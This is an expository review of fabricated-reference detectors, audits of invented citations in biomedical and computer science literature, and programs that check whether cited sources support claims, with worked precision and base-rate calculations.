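Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can make a program look better at detecting fabricated references than it is. Genuine references made up 86% of the test set, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 86% accurate.

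Shi and colleagues also tested GPTZero and GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on the same references. Both flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 1,380 genuine references and missed 101 of the 467 bad ones, while GPTZero flagged 1,358 and missed 129.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because results varied widely between test sets. Shi and colleagues also built an artificial set of 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, made by altering details such as titles, authors, venues and DOIs. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the genuine references in the artificial set but 48% of those in the set from real manuscripts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% in the artificial set and 26% in the real one. Differences this large suggest that the results depended heavily on how the references were presented or how the models were run. Shi and colleagues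 found that commercial models did not reliably search for a reference even when told to, so some verdicts may have been guesses from memory.

CiteAudit passes a reference only if the title, authors, web address and venue all match the evidence, so a real paper with one wrong author name counts as hallucinated. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced the language model that judges matches with exact text comparison. The program still caught every bad reference, but its precision fell from 86% to 23% because it now flagged references over abbreviations, small typos and formatting differences.

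#### GPTZero

Shmatko and colleagues earlier reported GPTZero's claim to catch 99 of 100 flawed references, but they named no test set and gave only recall. The later technical report covers a test on 98 difficult references from government documents, consulting reports and conference submissions that GPTZero had investigated. At least two people reviewed each reference, and they labelled 52 as fake. The program flagged 51 as fake and was right about 49, a precision of 96.1%.

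Shmatko and Esau measured the false positive rate on 419 real references from published papers. The program labelled two of them as fake, but it also labelled 26 as partial matches and two as unknown. An editor who checked everything short of a full match would have had to look into 30 references, or 7% of the total. Some of the partial matches may reflect real mistakes in the published papers.

A false positive rate of 0.5% is far below the 47% that Shi and colleagues measured for the same product. The program may have changed between the two tests. Shmatko and colleagues had described a tool that flagged anything it could not find online, whereas the later report describes separate labels for "fake", "unknown" and "unsure". The two tests also used different references. Both teams had an interest in the result, and Shi and colleagues were promoting a competing program. Badalova and Mayr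 did not test GPTZero, so their study can't resolve the discrepancy.

#### sciwrite-lint

*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks references and other parts of a manuscript on the author's own computer. The abstract reports an evaluation on 30 papers the developer had not looked at beforehand, 13 from arXiv and 17 from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology.

Samsonau planted 68 errors in the papers, and the program found 67 of them, which gives the headline recall of 98.5%. Of the 68 errors, 38 were citations in the text that pointed to no entry in the bibliography, and 30 were broken cross-references within a paper. A program can find both kinds without looking anything up, so this recall doesn't measure how well it detects fabricated references.

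The results for real references were much worse. The full check finished on 27 of the papers and produced 1,755 warnings. Of these, 1,334 were for references the program could not find, an average of 49 per paper. Most of those came from PDFs whose references had no DOI, so the program had to search by title.

Samsonau had Claude Sonnet judge the top 20 warnings of all kinds from each paper, 379 in total. It rated 14% as correct, 60% as false and 26% as uncertain. Even if every uncertain warning were correct, precision would be 40%. Claude Sonnet is also an AI model, and its verdicts could be wrong. Samsonau has since replaced the simple title search with one that also scores authors, year and venue, but the paper does not report a new false positive rate for the 30 papers.

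### Why most flags are wrong when fabrication is rare

Nearly a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were problematic, as were 14% of those in CiteAudit's test on real manuscripts. Fabricated references are much rarer in most manuscripts, so a checker's precision is lower on them even if it works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose that a publisher checks 100,000 references, and that 0.14% of them are fabricated. There are then 140 fabricated references and 99,860 genuine ones. A checker with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 133 of the fabricated references and 999 of the genuine ones. Its precision is 133 out of 1,132, or about 12%. In general:

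precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The developers' figures give similar results. In CiteAudit's own test, 82% of its flags were correct. If 0.14% of references were fabricated, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 140 true flags and about 3,457 false ones, a precision of 3.9%. GPTZero's figures would give 132 true flags and 477 false ones, a precision of about 22%. These calculations assume that fabricated references in ordinary manuscripts are as easy to catch as the bad references in the tests.

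A checker with 95% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.13%, or one false flag for every 750 genuine references, for half of its flags to be correct. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.13%, a developer would have to run the checker on roughly 2,250 genuine references and get no false flags. GPTZero's set of 419 is too small for this, and its two false flags are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.7%.

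If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references and its errors are independent, a paper with 80 genuine references has a 55% chance of being flagged at least once. A rule that automatically rejected papers after one flag would therefore reject more than half of such papers.

Precision rises quickly as fabrication becomes more common. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 1.91% of references posted in 2025 on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly in the social sciences, were hallucinated. At that rate, the checker in the example would have a precision of 65%. If a tenth of the references in one bibliography were fabricated, its precision there would be 91%. Several flags in one paper are therefore stronger evidence of fabrication than the same number spread over several papers, unless a badly extracted PDF caused them all.

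### What a second check adds

A second check can remove many of the false flags, but fewer if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table continues the example of 100,000 references, 140 of them fabricated. In the last three rows, the second check examines only the references that the first one flagged and upholds 95% of the true flags.

| Checks | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Fabricated references missed |
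|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 133 | 999 | 12% | 7 |
| Plus a second checker that independently clears 99% of false flags | 126 | 10 | 93% | 14 |
| Plus a second checker that clears 74% of false flags | 126 | 264 | 32% | 14 |
| Plus a person who clears 95% of false flags | 126 | 50 | 72% | 14 |

The second row is the ideal case, in which the two checkers' errors are unrelated. This is unlikely if both use the same indexes or start from the same damaged text. A technical report that is missing from Crossref may also be missing from Semantic Scholar, and a title garbled during extraction will fail in both. To make the errors less related, the second check should extract the reference again and search different sources.

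The 74% in the third row comes from *Testing Our Foundations*. The paper had 904 references that appeared to cite computing education venues but that its program had not linked to any publication of the ACM, a computing society. It searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and cleared the 74% that had a match. It then searched for the remaining 239 by hand, several times if necessary, and counted a reference as hallucinated only if it found no valid record and the reference contained verifiably false details.

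Human confirmation can work better than a second lookup because a person can recognise a garbled title, open the journal's table of contents or ask the author for a copy. A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise precision to 100%. If the reviewer instead wrongly upholds one false flag in 20, as the fourth row assumes, more than a quarter of the confirmed flags are still wrong. A reviewer can easily make this mistake by repeating the program's search, finding nothing and taking that as confirmation.

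Human checking also takes time. With the first checker alone, a person would have to examine 1,132 flags, about eight or nine for every fabricated reference found. Adding an independent second checker would reduce the number of flags to about 136, but 14 fabricated references would be missed instead of seven. Reviewing the flags would not uncover the missed references, because the programs would have passed them as genuine.

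## How many fabricated references get through review

When fabricated references are rare, most of a checker's flags are false, so an audit that only counts flags produces an inflated figure, such as the 17% for AI survey papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. Two much larger audits, both released in May 2026, avoided this mistake. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University confirmed individual cases. A team based at Cornell and other universities measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since language models came into use, without deciding whether any particular reference was fabricated. Both teams examined PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers, but their results differ by a factor of about 20.

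### Confirming cases one at a time

Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covered about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, with 125.6 million references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The program took each reference that carried a PubMed ID and fetched the record registered under that ID.
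2. It compared the text of the reference with the record and set aside the mismatches.
3. A series of filters, including a language model, removed harmless differences such as shortened titles.
4. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a work turned up under another identifier, the team counted an ordinary reference error. If it turned up nowhere, they counted the reference as fabricated.

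Researchers using an automated program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked in a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

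Many news reports cite a twelvefold increase, but Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that this is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz told the reporter 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that one reason is that reviews have longer bibliographies. Because the rate is per paper, reviews could have a higher rate even if each of their references were no more likely to be fabricated.

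The program's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references are probably real. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, noted that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but objected that the letter omitted considerable detail about the methods. The team did not estimate recall, a limitation that Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also lists. The audit therefore gives a fairly reliable minimum but does not show how many fabricated references it missed.

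### Measuring the rise above an earlier baseline

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, beginning in 2020. They searched for each reference's title in a local index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again reduced this to 1.54%, and a final search of Google Scholar matched some of the rest.

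Many of the remaining unmatched references were real works with garbled titles or works that no index lists. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. If 0.50% of references had no match before 2023 and 0.77% have none now, then 7,700 of a million new references have no match, and ordinary errors would account for about 5,000 of them. The other 2,700 would be counted as fabricated, although the method does not show which ones they are.

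| Archive | References examined | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, and they calculated its count by scaling up a sample of a tenth of its papers, so the estimate is much less exact than it looks.

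The method would overcount if anything besides language models made references harder to match after 2022. For example, indexes have had years to add the works that a 2021 paper cites, but a paper from August 2025 may cite a report posted the month before. Authors may also have begun to cite more technical reports and other works that indexes cover poorly. Zhao and colleagues ran sensitivity tests and got similar results, but comparing against an earlier baseline can't rule out every such change.

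The method also misses any fabricated reference with a real title, because it compares only titles. Such references may be common. *Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing education papers, found 30 fabricated references, 17 of which paired a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a probable lower bound, partly because their matching tolerates misspellings and formatting errors.

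### Why the two results for PubMed Central differ

Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Zhao's estimated rate for that month was about one reference in 370, while Topaz's figures for the last quarter of 2025 work out at about one in 7,700 of the references checked.

The audit by Topaz's team probably undercounts fabricated references, mainly because it covered only references with a PubMed ID. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team checked 97.1 million such references and excluded the 23% that had no ID. A nonexistent article has no PubMed ID of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's ID. Most fabricated references probably carry none.

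A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested how some fabricated references got a PubMed ID. Few journals ask authors for these IDs, so publishers or the archive probably add them with software that looks for approximate matches. If so, Topaz's team mostly caught fabricated references that the software had mistaken for real papers. This explanation is a guess, but the ID filter would exclude most fabricated references even if the guess is wrong. The same reader found a 2025 materials science paper, in a journal outside PubMed, with at least nine apparently fabricated references, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

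The two results may be compatible. If nearly all the fabricated references were among the 23% that Topaz's team excluded, Zhao and colleagues' overall rate of 0.27% would mean that about 1.2% of that group were fabricated. That is plausible, but neither team measured the rate in that group. The true number in PubMed Central is probably much closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate, because Topaz's audit left out the references most likely to be fabricated. Topaz's audit is better evidence that particular papers contain fabricated references, because an editor can look up each case.

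Each audit searched Google Scholar and so could also miss fabricated works that already have entries there.

### Why conference audits disagree

Audits of computer science conferences have found fabricated or untraceable references in about 1% to more than 5% of papers. The largest audit of language technology research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), examined every paper, including workshop papers, from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025.

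| Audit | Papers | What counted | Who confirmed the flags | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Invented works, and real works with errors typical of language models | Human experts | 53 (1.1%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues (RefChecker) | Papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | A language model with web search | About 5% at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, with at least two each |
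| Xu and colleagues (GhostCite) | 56,381 from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Untraceable works and seriously wrong titles | 16 research assistants | 604 (1.07%), rising to 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | Nonexistent works, and references with at least two key details wrong | The three authors | 295 (1.65%), rising to 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | The 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium, on computing education | References with verifiably false details | Two reviewers | 7 (2.3%) |

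GPTZero and RefChecker both covered NeurIPS 2025. GPTZero listed 53 papers with one or more fabricated references, while RefChecker's rate implies about 260 papers with two or more. Their definitions are similar, since both include real works cited with the wrong authors. But GPTZero's list is incomplete. Shmatko and colleagues wrote that they had found hundreds of fabricated references and published 100 that a person had confirmed. The "about 1%" that Ansari and others give for NeurIPS is therefore a minimum.

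RefChecker's figure could be too high, because its flags are "likely" cases and a language model made the final check. If half of the flags were wrong and the errors were independent, only a quarter of the papers with exactly two flags would have two fabricated references.

Checking flagged references by hand can greatly reduce the number counted as fabricated. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' program flagged, 1,301 were real academic works, 490 were websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid. Without human confirmation, the audit would have reported more than three times as many invalid references. Sakai and colleagues confirmed fabricated references in 295 of 2,950 suspect papers. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabricated one, compared with 59 of the 77 papers with four or more flags.

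The definition of a fabricated reference matters most when comparing GhostCite with RefChecker. GhostCite found 11 affected papers at USENIX Security in six years, while RefChecker's rate implies about 22 at the 2025 conference alone, each with at least two likely fabrications. GhostCite flagged a reference only if no title was at least 90% similar, so it missed references that combine a real paper's exact title with invented authors, which RefChecker counts as fabricated.

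Xu and colleagues also counted some references to real papers as fabricated. Sixteen papers in their collection cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a wrong title. The error may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. These references would also count as fabricated under Topaz's definition, since no publication has that title, unless a filter matched it to the real one.

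Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that their program had passed and found no invalid ones. That sample is too small to rule out a miss rate as high as 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 missed references among the 2.2 million in the audit.

Two of the audits searched only part of each bibliography. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences of the ACL, the main computational linguistics society, and they stopped checking a paper once they had found one fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations* never checked about 64% of its 113,588 references for fabrication, because those references matched no record of the ACM, the computing society, and did not appear to cite a computing education venue. Its figure of 2.3% is therefore probably too low, but it rests on only seven papers, so chance alone could have produced it from a true rate anywhere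 between about 1% and 5%.

These differences make it unsafe to rank conferences or fields by their published rates. The increase within each audit is more reliable because the method stayed the same. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, the rate was 3.7% overall and above 3% even in the main programme.

### What moderation and peer review let through

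Zhao and colleagues also compared papers on arXiv with 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, nonexistent references were about 4.5 times as common in the rejected manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references in submissions passed moderation.

ArXiv's moderators do not systematically check bibliographies, so this figure does not measure how well such a check would work. They reject manuscripts for other faults, and manuscripts with those faults tend to contain more fabricated references. If the two figures cover the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the nonexistent ones.

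Journals seem to remove few of the fabricated references that reach them in preprints. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, compared them with the versions later published in journals, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Preprint authors may have removed some of the others themselves while revising. The comparison also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure how often journals turn away manuscripts with fabricated references. Some of the references that remained may be real works that the indexes lack, which a journal would have no reason to remove.

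Prestigious journals also publish papers with fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the rate of fabricated references was markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by citation impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth. For journals between these two groups, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Russinovich and colleagues found likely fabricated references even in award-winning papers.

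There is weak evidence that conference reviewers filter out some papers with fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged at least one reference in 30% of the public preprints submitted in the review round for ACL 2025, and in 18% of the papers published at the conference. But most of the program's flags are false, and only about 16% of submissions in that round were public.

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Many of the publishers probably didn't know about the problem yet.

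### Who checks, and who is responsible

Xu and colleagues' survey suggests why so few people intervene. Of 75 researchers who used AI tools, 31 said they encountered hallucinated references often or very often, and 13 admitted to citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Yet 24 of the 30 reviewers said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. When respondents came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% checked it privately or ignored it instead of reporting it.

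Of the 94 respondents, 86 said authors were mainly responsible for accurate references, while 3.2% named reviewers and 2.1% named publishers. This view is reasonable, since authors choose the references, but it means that no one else feels obliged to check them. About three quarters considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors, and 70.2% strongly supported automated checks at submission. The respondents included volunteers from social media, who may care more about the issue than most researchers.

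Papers with fabricated references tend to have less experienced authors. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers the last author, often the senior member of a team, had published by 2022. On arXiv, this count was 62% lower for papers with fabricated references than for similar papers without them. It was 73% lower on SSRN but only 27% lower in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references, perhaps because fewer people read the bibliography before submission. By 2025 the less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group.

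Even experienced researchers can overlook fabricated references, however. Topaz told 林 that the idea for the audit came from a near miss. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but the journal's editor questioned one. The chatbot had inserted it, and the cited work did not exist.

### How far language models are the cause

The timing strongly suggests that language models are the cause. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences and found untraceable references in all four from 2025 but none from 2021. *Testing Our Foundations* covered papers from 2021 onwards and found fabricated references only in those from 2025 and 2026.

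Timing alone does not rule out other changes in publishing as the cause, but Zhao and colleagues found a more direct link to language models. They estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. The correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields, so much of the difference has other sources or reflects errors in the estimates. Careless authors might also be more likely to use AI, but that would not explain where the invented references came from.

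Some untraceable references have causes other than language models. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, before the rate rose to 1.61% in 2025. A 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, cites a paper on secure computing called "Heimdallr" that is not in the conference proceedings where it supposedly appeared. Authors also copy faulty references from each other and from databases, so Sakai and colleagues warn against treating a fabricated reference as proof that a paper's authors used AI.

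Topaz's team did not establish a cause either. The letter lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals PubMed indexes as possible contributors. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects, which suggests a paper mill. A paper mill can also use a language model, so the paper mill and AI explanations can both be true.

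It is also unclear why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually spends between submission and publication. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same timing on preprint servers, where papers appear soon after submission. They suggest that the cause was newer AI tools that search the web and assemble references for the user. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that the 2025 increase at conferences came from AI agents that write whole sections of a paper. Neither Zhao's team nor Xu's tested its explanation.

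The audits also can't show what authors asked the language model to do. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a NeurIPS statement arguing that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it only to format the reference. That probably happened in some cases, including the "Mineclip" reference that its authors corrected. It is a less convincing explanation for most of GPTZero's 100 examples, because Ansari could not match any part of 66 of them to a real work.

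## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

### How often citations misstate their source

Miscitation, in which the cited work is real but does not support the claim, is far more common than fabrication. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 audits in which people compared about 32,000 citing claims in medical publications with the works they cited. The claims dated from 1984 to 2022, and 16.9% were wrong in some way. In 8.0% the error was major, which usually means the source does not support the claim at all. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025.

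In one of the earliest audits, from 1985, one major error was the statement that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The cited source never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was a reference to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many auditors also object when an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. This happened in 5.3% of claims.

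The error rate has not improved in four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a total of 25.4% and the 2025 analysis reported 16.9%, but the drop comes from a change of method. Some audits reported only how many references they had checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. For those audits, the 2025 analysis estimated the number of citing claims from an average of 1.56 per reference. The same adjustment lowers the 2015 result to 17.0%. The true rate may be higher, since audits that did not need the adjustment averaged 21.5%. Individual audits differ so much that a new one could find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

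The best-known case of inaccurate citation involves a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick on addiction among hospital patients. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 analysis suggesting that inaccurate citations of the letter may have contributed to the opioid epidemic in the United States. The letter's title, "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics", does not mention that the patients were in hospital and had no history of addiction. A program that compared only the title with the claim that opioids are not addictive would probably accept the citation. To catch the error, the program has to check the letter's text and detect that the claim omits these restrictions.

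### From a sentence to a verdict

A program that checks support works in four steps:

1. It isolates the part of the citing sentence that belongs to one reference. A sentence may cite three works for three different points.
2. It obtains the cited paper, preferably in full.
3. It finds the passages that bear on the claim.
4. It compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted".

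Sarol and colleagues tested an early program of this kind in 2024. They first had five life-science students label 3,063 real citations of 100 highly cited biomedical articles. Later teams use this collection, called Citation-Integrity, to test their own programs. The students found errors in 39% of the citations. That rate is not comparable with the 16.9% from the medical audits, partly because in about a third of the errors a reader could not tell what the reference was meant to support, often because it was one of several cited together. The sample also consisted of papers that cited the same article repeatedly.

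The 2024 program used the whole citing sentence as the claim. It ranked the sentences of the cited article by how well they matched and passed the top 20 to a classifier, which labelled the citation accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. The main score was macro F1. The F1 score for one label combines its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 80 of 100 citations are accurate, 10 contain minor errors and 10 contain major errors. A program that calls every citation accurate is right 80% of the time, but its F1 scores for the three labels are 0.89, 0 and 0, which gives a macro F1 of 0.30.

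The program reached a macro F1 of 0.52. The top 20 sentences included only about half of those the students had marked as evidence, and the program's score rose to 0.75 when it received the marked sentences instead. GPT-4 scored 0.45 using five retrieved sentences. It recognised 90% of accurate citations but very few inaccurate ones, so it would have been of little use to an editor.

### Rewriting the claim before the search

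A citing sentence often contains more than its source should have to support. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding before verifying* that this causes errors in both the search for evidence and the verdict. They propose claim normalization, in which a language model rewrites the sentence before either step.

Suppose that a manuscript contains this sentence: "Falls are costly to treat (reference 4), but regular walking halves their number in people over 75, who also gain better balance (reference 5), so every clinic should offer it." For reference 5, the model makes three changes:

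1. Scope delimitation keeps only the part that reference 5 should support. The cost of falls and the advice to clinics disappear, and "their number" becomes "the number of falls".
2. Perspective alignment makes the cited study the subject, so that the sentence begins "The study found that regular walking halves the number of falls". Without this step, models sometimes failed to connect a phrase such as "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report" with the paper in front of them.
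3. Proposition consolidation joins the separate points with "and": "The study found that regular walking halves the number of falls and improves balance in people over 75." The program then has to look for evidence on balance as well as on falls.

To test the method, three experts in information science labelled 1,444 real citations from their field. They used six categories, shown here with invented examples for the claim that regular walking halves the number of falls in people over 75.

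| Category | What the cited paper contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A survey of hearing loss | Major error |
| Peripheral | A trial of walking that measured only speed | Major error |
| Misreported | A trial in which falls dropped by a fifth | Major error |
| Contradicted | A trial in which walkers fell more often | Major error |
| Partially supported | A trial in which falls halved, but only among women in care homes | Minor error |
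| Accurate | A trial in which falls halved among people over 75 | None |

If more than one category applied, the experts chose the one highest in the table. Under this scheme, the usual miscitation of Porter and Jick's letter would probably count as a minor error, because the letter supports the claim for some patients. The grade measures how far a claim departs from its source, which can differ greatly from how much harm the claim does.

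He and colleagues compared 18 classifiers on 144 citations held back for testing. Each classifier only had to decide whether a citation was accurate, had a minor error or had a major error. Nine were encoders, smaller language models that the team trained on 1,154 of the labelled citations. The other nine were large language models that received only instructions.

| Average macro F1 | Best result without rewriting | Best result with rewriting | Average gain | With human-written claims and human-chosen passages |
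|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine encoders | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Nine large language models | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The paper gives the gains as 12% and 10%, but these are percentage points of macro F1. The second gain looks slightly smaller in the table because the averages there are rounded. Scores differed greatly between language models. With rewriting, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.69, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.36.

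Better evidence accounted for most of the improvement. By the paper's measure of effect size, for encoders the choice of evidence mattered 3.7 times as much as the wording of the claim, and for large language models about 11 times as much. Five of the 18 classifiers did best when the program searched for evidence using the rewritten sentence and the classifier then judged the original.

The encoders' scores improved unevenly as the search found more evidence. A conventional keyword search with the original sentence found 38% of the evidence that the experts had marked, and the encoders' average score with that evidence was 0.425. A language model found 50% with the original sentence and 64% with the rewritten one, which gave average scores of 0.439 and 0.551. With the 64% set, the encoders did as well as with the experts' selection. The missing 36% probably mattered little because the experts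 had marked about seven sentences per claim, some redundant.

Even when people prepared the claims and passages, the large language models averaged only 0.57, so judging whether a passage supported the claim was still difficult for most of them. GPT-5-mini did much better with the same material, scoring 0.75.

The comparison slightly favours rewriting, because each classifier's best result with rewriting was chosen from seven settings and its best result without rewriting from only three, all tested on the same 144 citations. This is unlikely to explain the gain, since every classifier got its best automated result using evidence found with rewritten claims. The method may not work as well in medicine or physics, where authors cite differently.

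Checking whether a source supports a claim costs more than checking whether the source exists. He et al. estimate a little over one cent per citation, mostly for running the full text of the cited paper through the language model. At 1.56 citing claims per reference, checking a manuscript with 80 references would cost about $1.50, compared with the $0.04 per paper that Russinovich et al. reported for RefChecker. Journals could reduce the cost by checking only the citations behind a paper's main conclusions.

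### What a program loses at each stage

An editor starts with a whole manuscript instead of prepared sentences. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tests a program that handles the entire process. After checking that the cited papers exist, RefVerifier downloads them, and a language model (GPT-5.6-terra) selects passages and gives one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported or not enough information.

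| Stage | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentences that contain citations | 300 paragraphs | 98% precision, 100% recall |
| Obtain the full text | 992 references from 23 papers | 57.6% obtained |
| Find the right passage in a full paper | 65 biomedical citations | Among the top three passages for 68% |
| Give a verdict on the right passages | 100 biomedical citations | 72% correct |
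| Whole process | 145 pairs of claim and reference from eight manuscripts | 71% of verdicts correct |

Finding sentences with citations is easy because the markers follow fixed patterns, although recall dropped to 93% on PDFs. Identifying which part of a sentence each reference is meant to support is harder. RefVerifier did this correctly 86% of the time in the eight manuscripts.

RefVerifier loses more references when obtaining the papers than at any other step. It found the full text for 86% of references in computer science and in physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 papers it could not obtain, 231 had no free copy online and 113 had one that it missed. It obtained 90% of papers from 2020 to 2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015, so it is least able to check older literature.

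Partial access to a source can be worse than no access. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier reported that it sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and judged the claim "not supported", when it should have warned that the source was inaccessible. About 7% of the files it downloaded did not match the cited work.

The 71% for the whole process already includes mistakes in finding passages. To estimate the share of all references that would get a correct verdict, it is therefore enough to multiply this figure by the share of papers the program can obtain, assuming that the two are independent:

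0.576 × 0.71 = 0.41

About 41% of references would get a correct verdict. If accuracy is the same in both fields, the same calculation gives 61% for computer science and 25% for biomedicine. The evidence that miscitation is common is strongest in medicine, but a program without access to subscription journals could check only a minority of medical references.

The 71% agreement is uncertain because it comes from eight manuscripts and one annotator. Most of the claims were sound. The most common disagreement, in 25 of 118 claims, was that RefVerifier answered "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". If 118 is the number of claims the annotator considered supported, a program that always answered "supported" would have agreed with the annotator on 81% of the 145 pairs, more than RefVerifier did, without catching any errors.

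An overly cautious program creates extra work for an editor who follows up every verdict short of full support. If a fifth of sound claims get such a verdict and 16.9% of all claims are wrong, about half of the flags would be false even if the program caught every error. Precision would still be far higher than for most existence checks on ordinary manuscripts, because wrong claims are much more common than fabricated references.

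### Judging a paper the program cannot read

*BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking claims whose cited source is behind a paywall. The program, BibAgent, collects freely available papers that also cite the source and checks whether their descriptions of it agree with the claim.

A language model first reduces each description to a short statement. It then groups the statements by topic and summarises each group in one sentence. Each group has a weight based on how often other papers cite its members and on the standing of the journals they appeared in, and the weights add up to 1. The model gives each group a vote: +1 if its summary supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 if it has no bearing on it. The score is

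score = sum of (weight × vote)

A score above 0.3 means "supported", and one below −0.3 means "miscitation". Scores in between are undecided, as is any case with fewer than six citing papers. If three groups with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 vote +1, 0 and −1, the score is 0.6 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the citation is labelled "supported".

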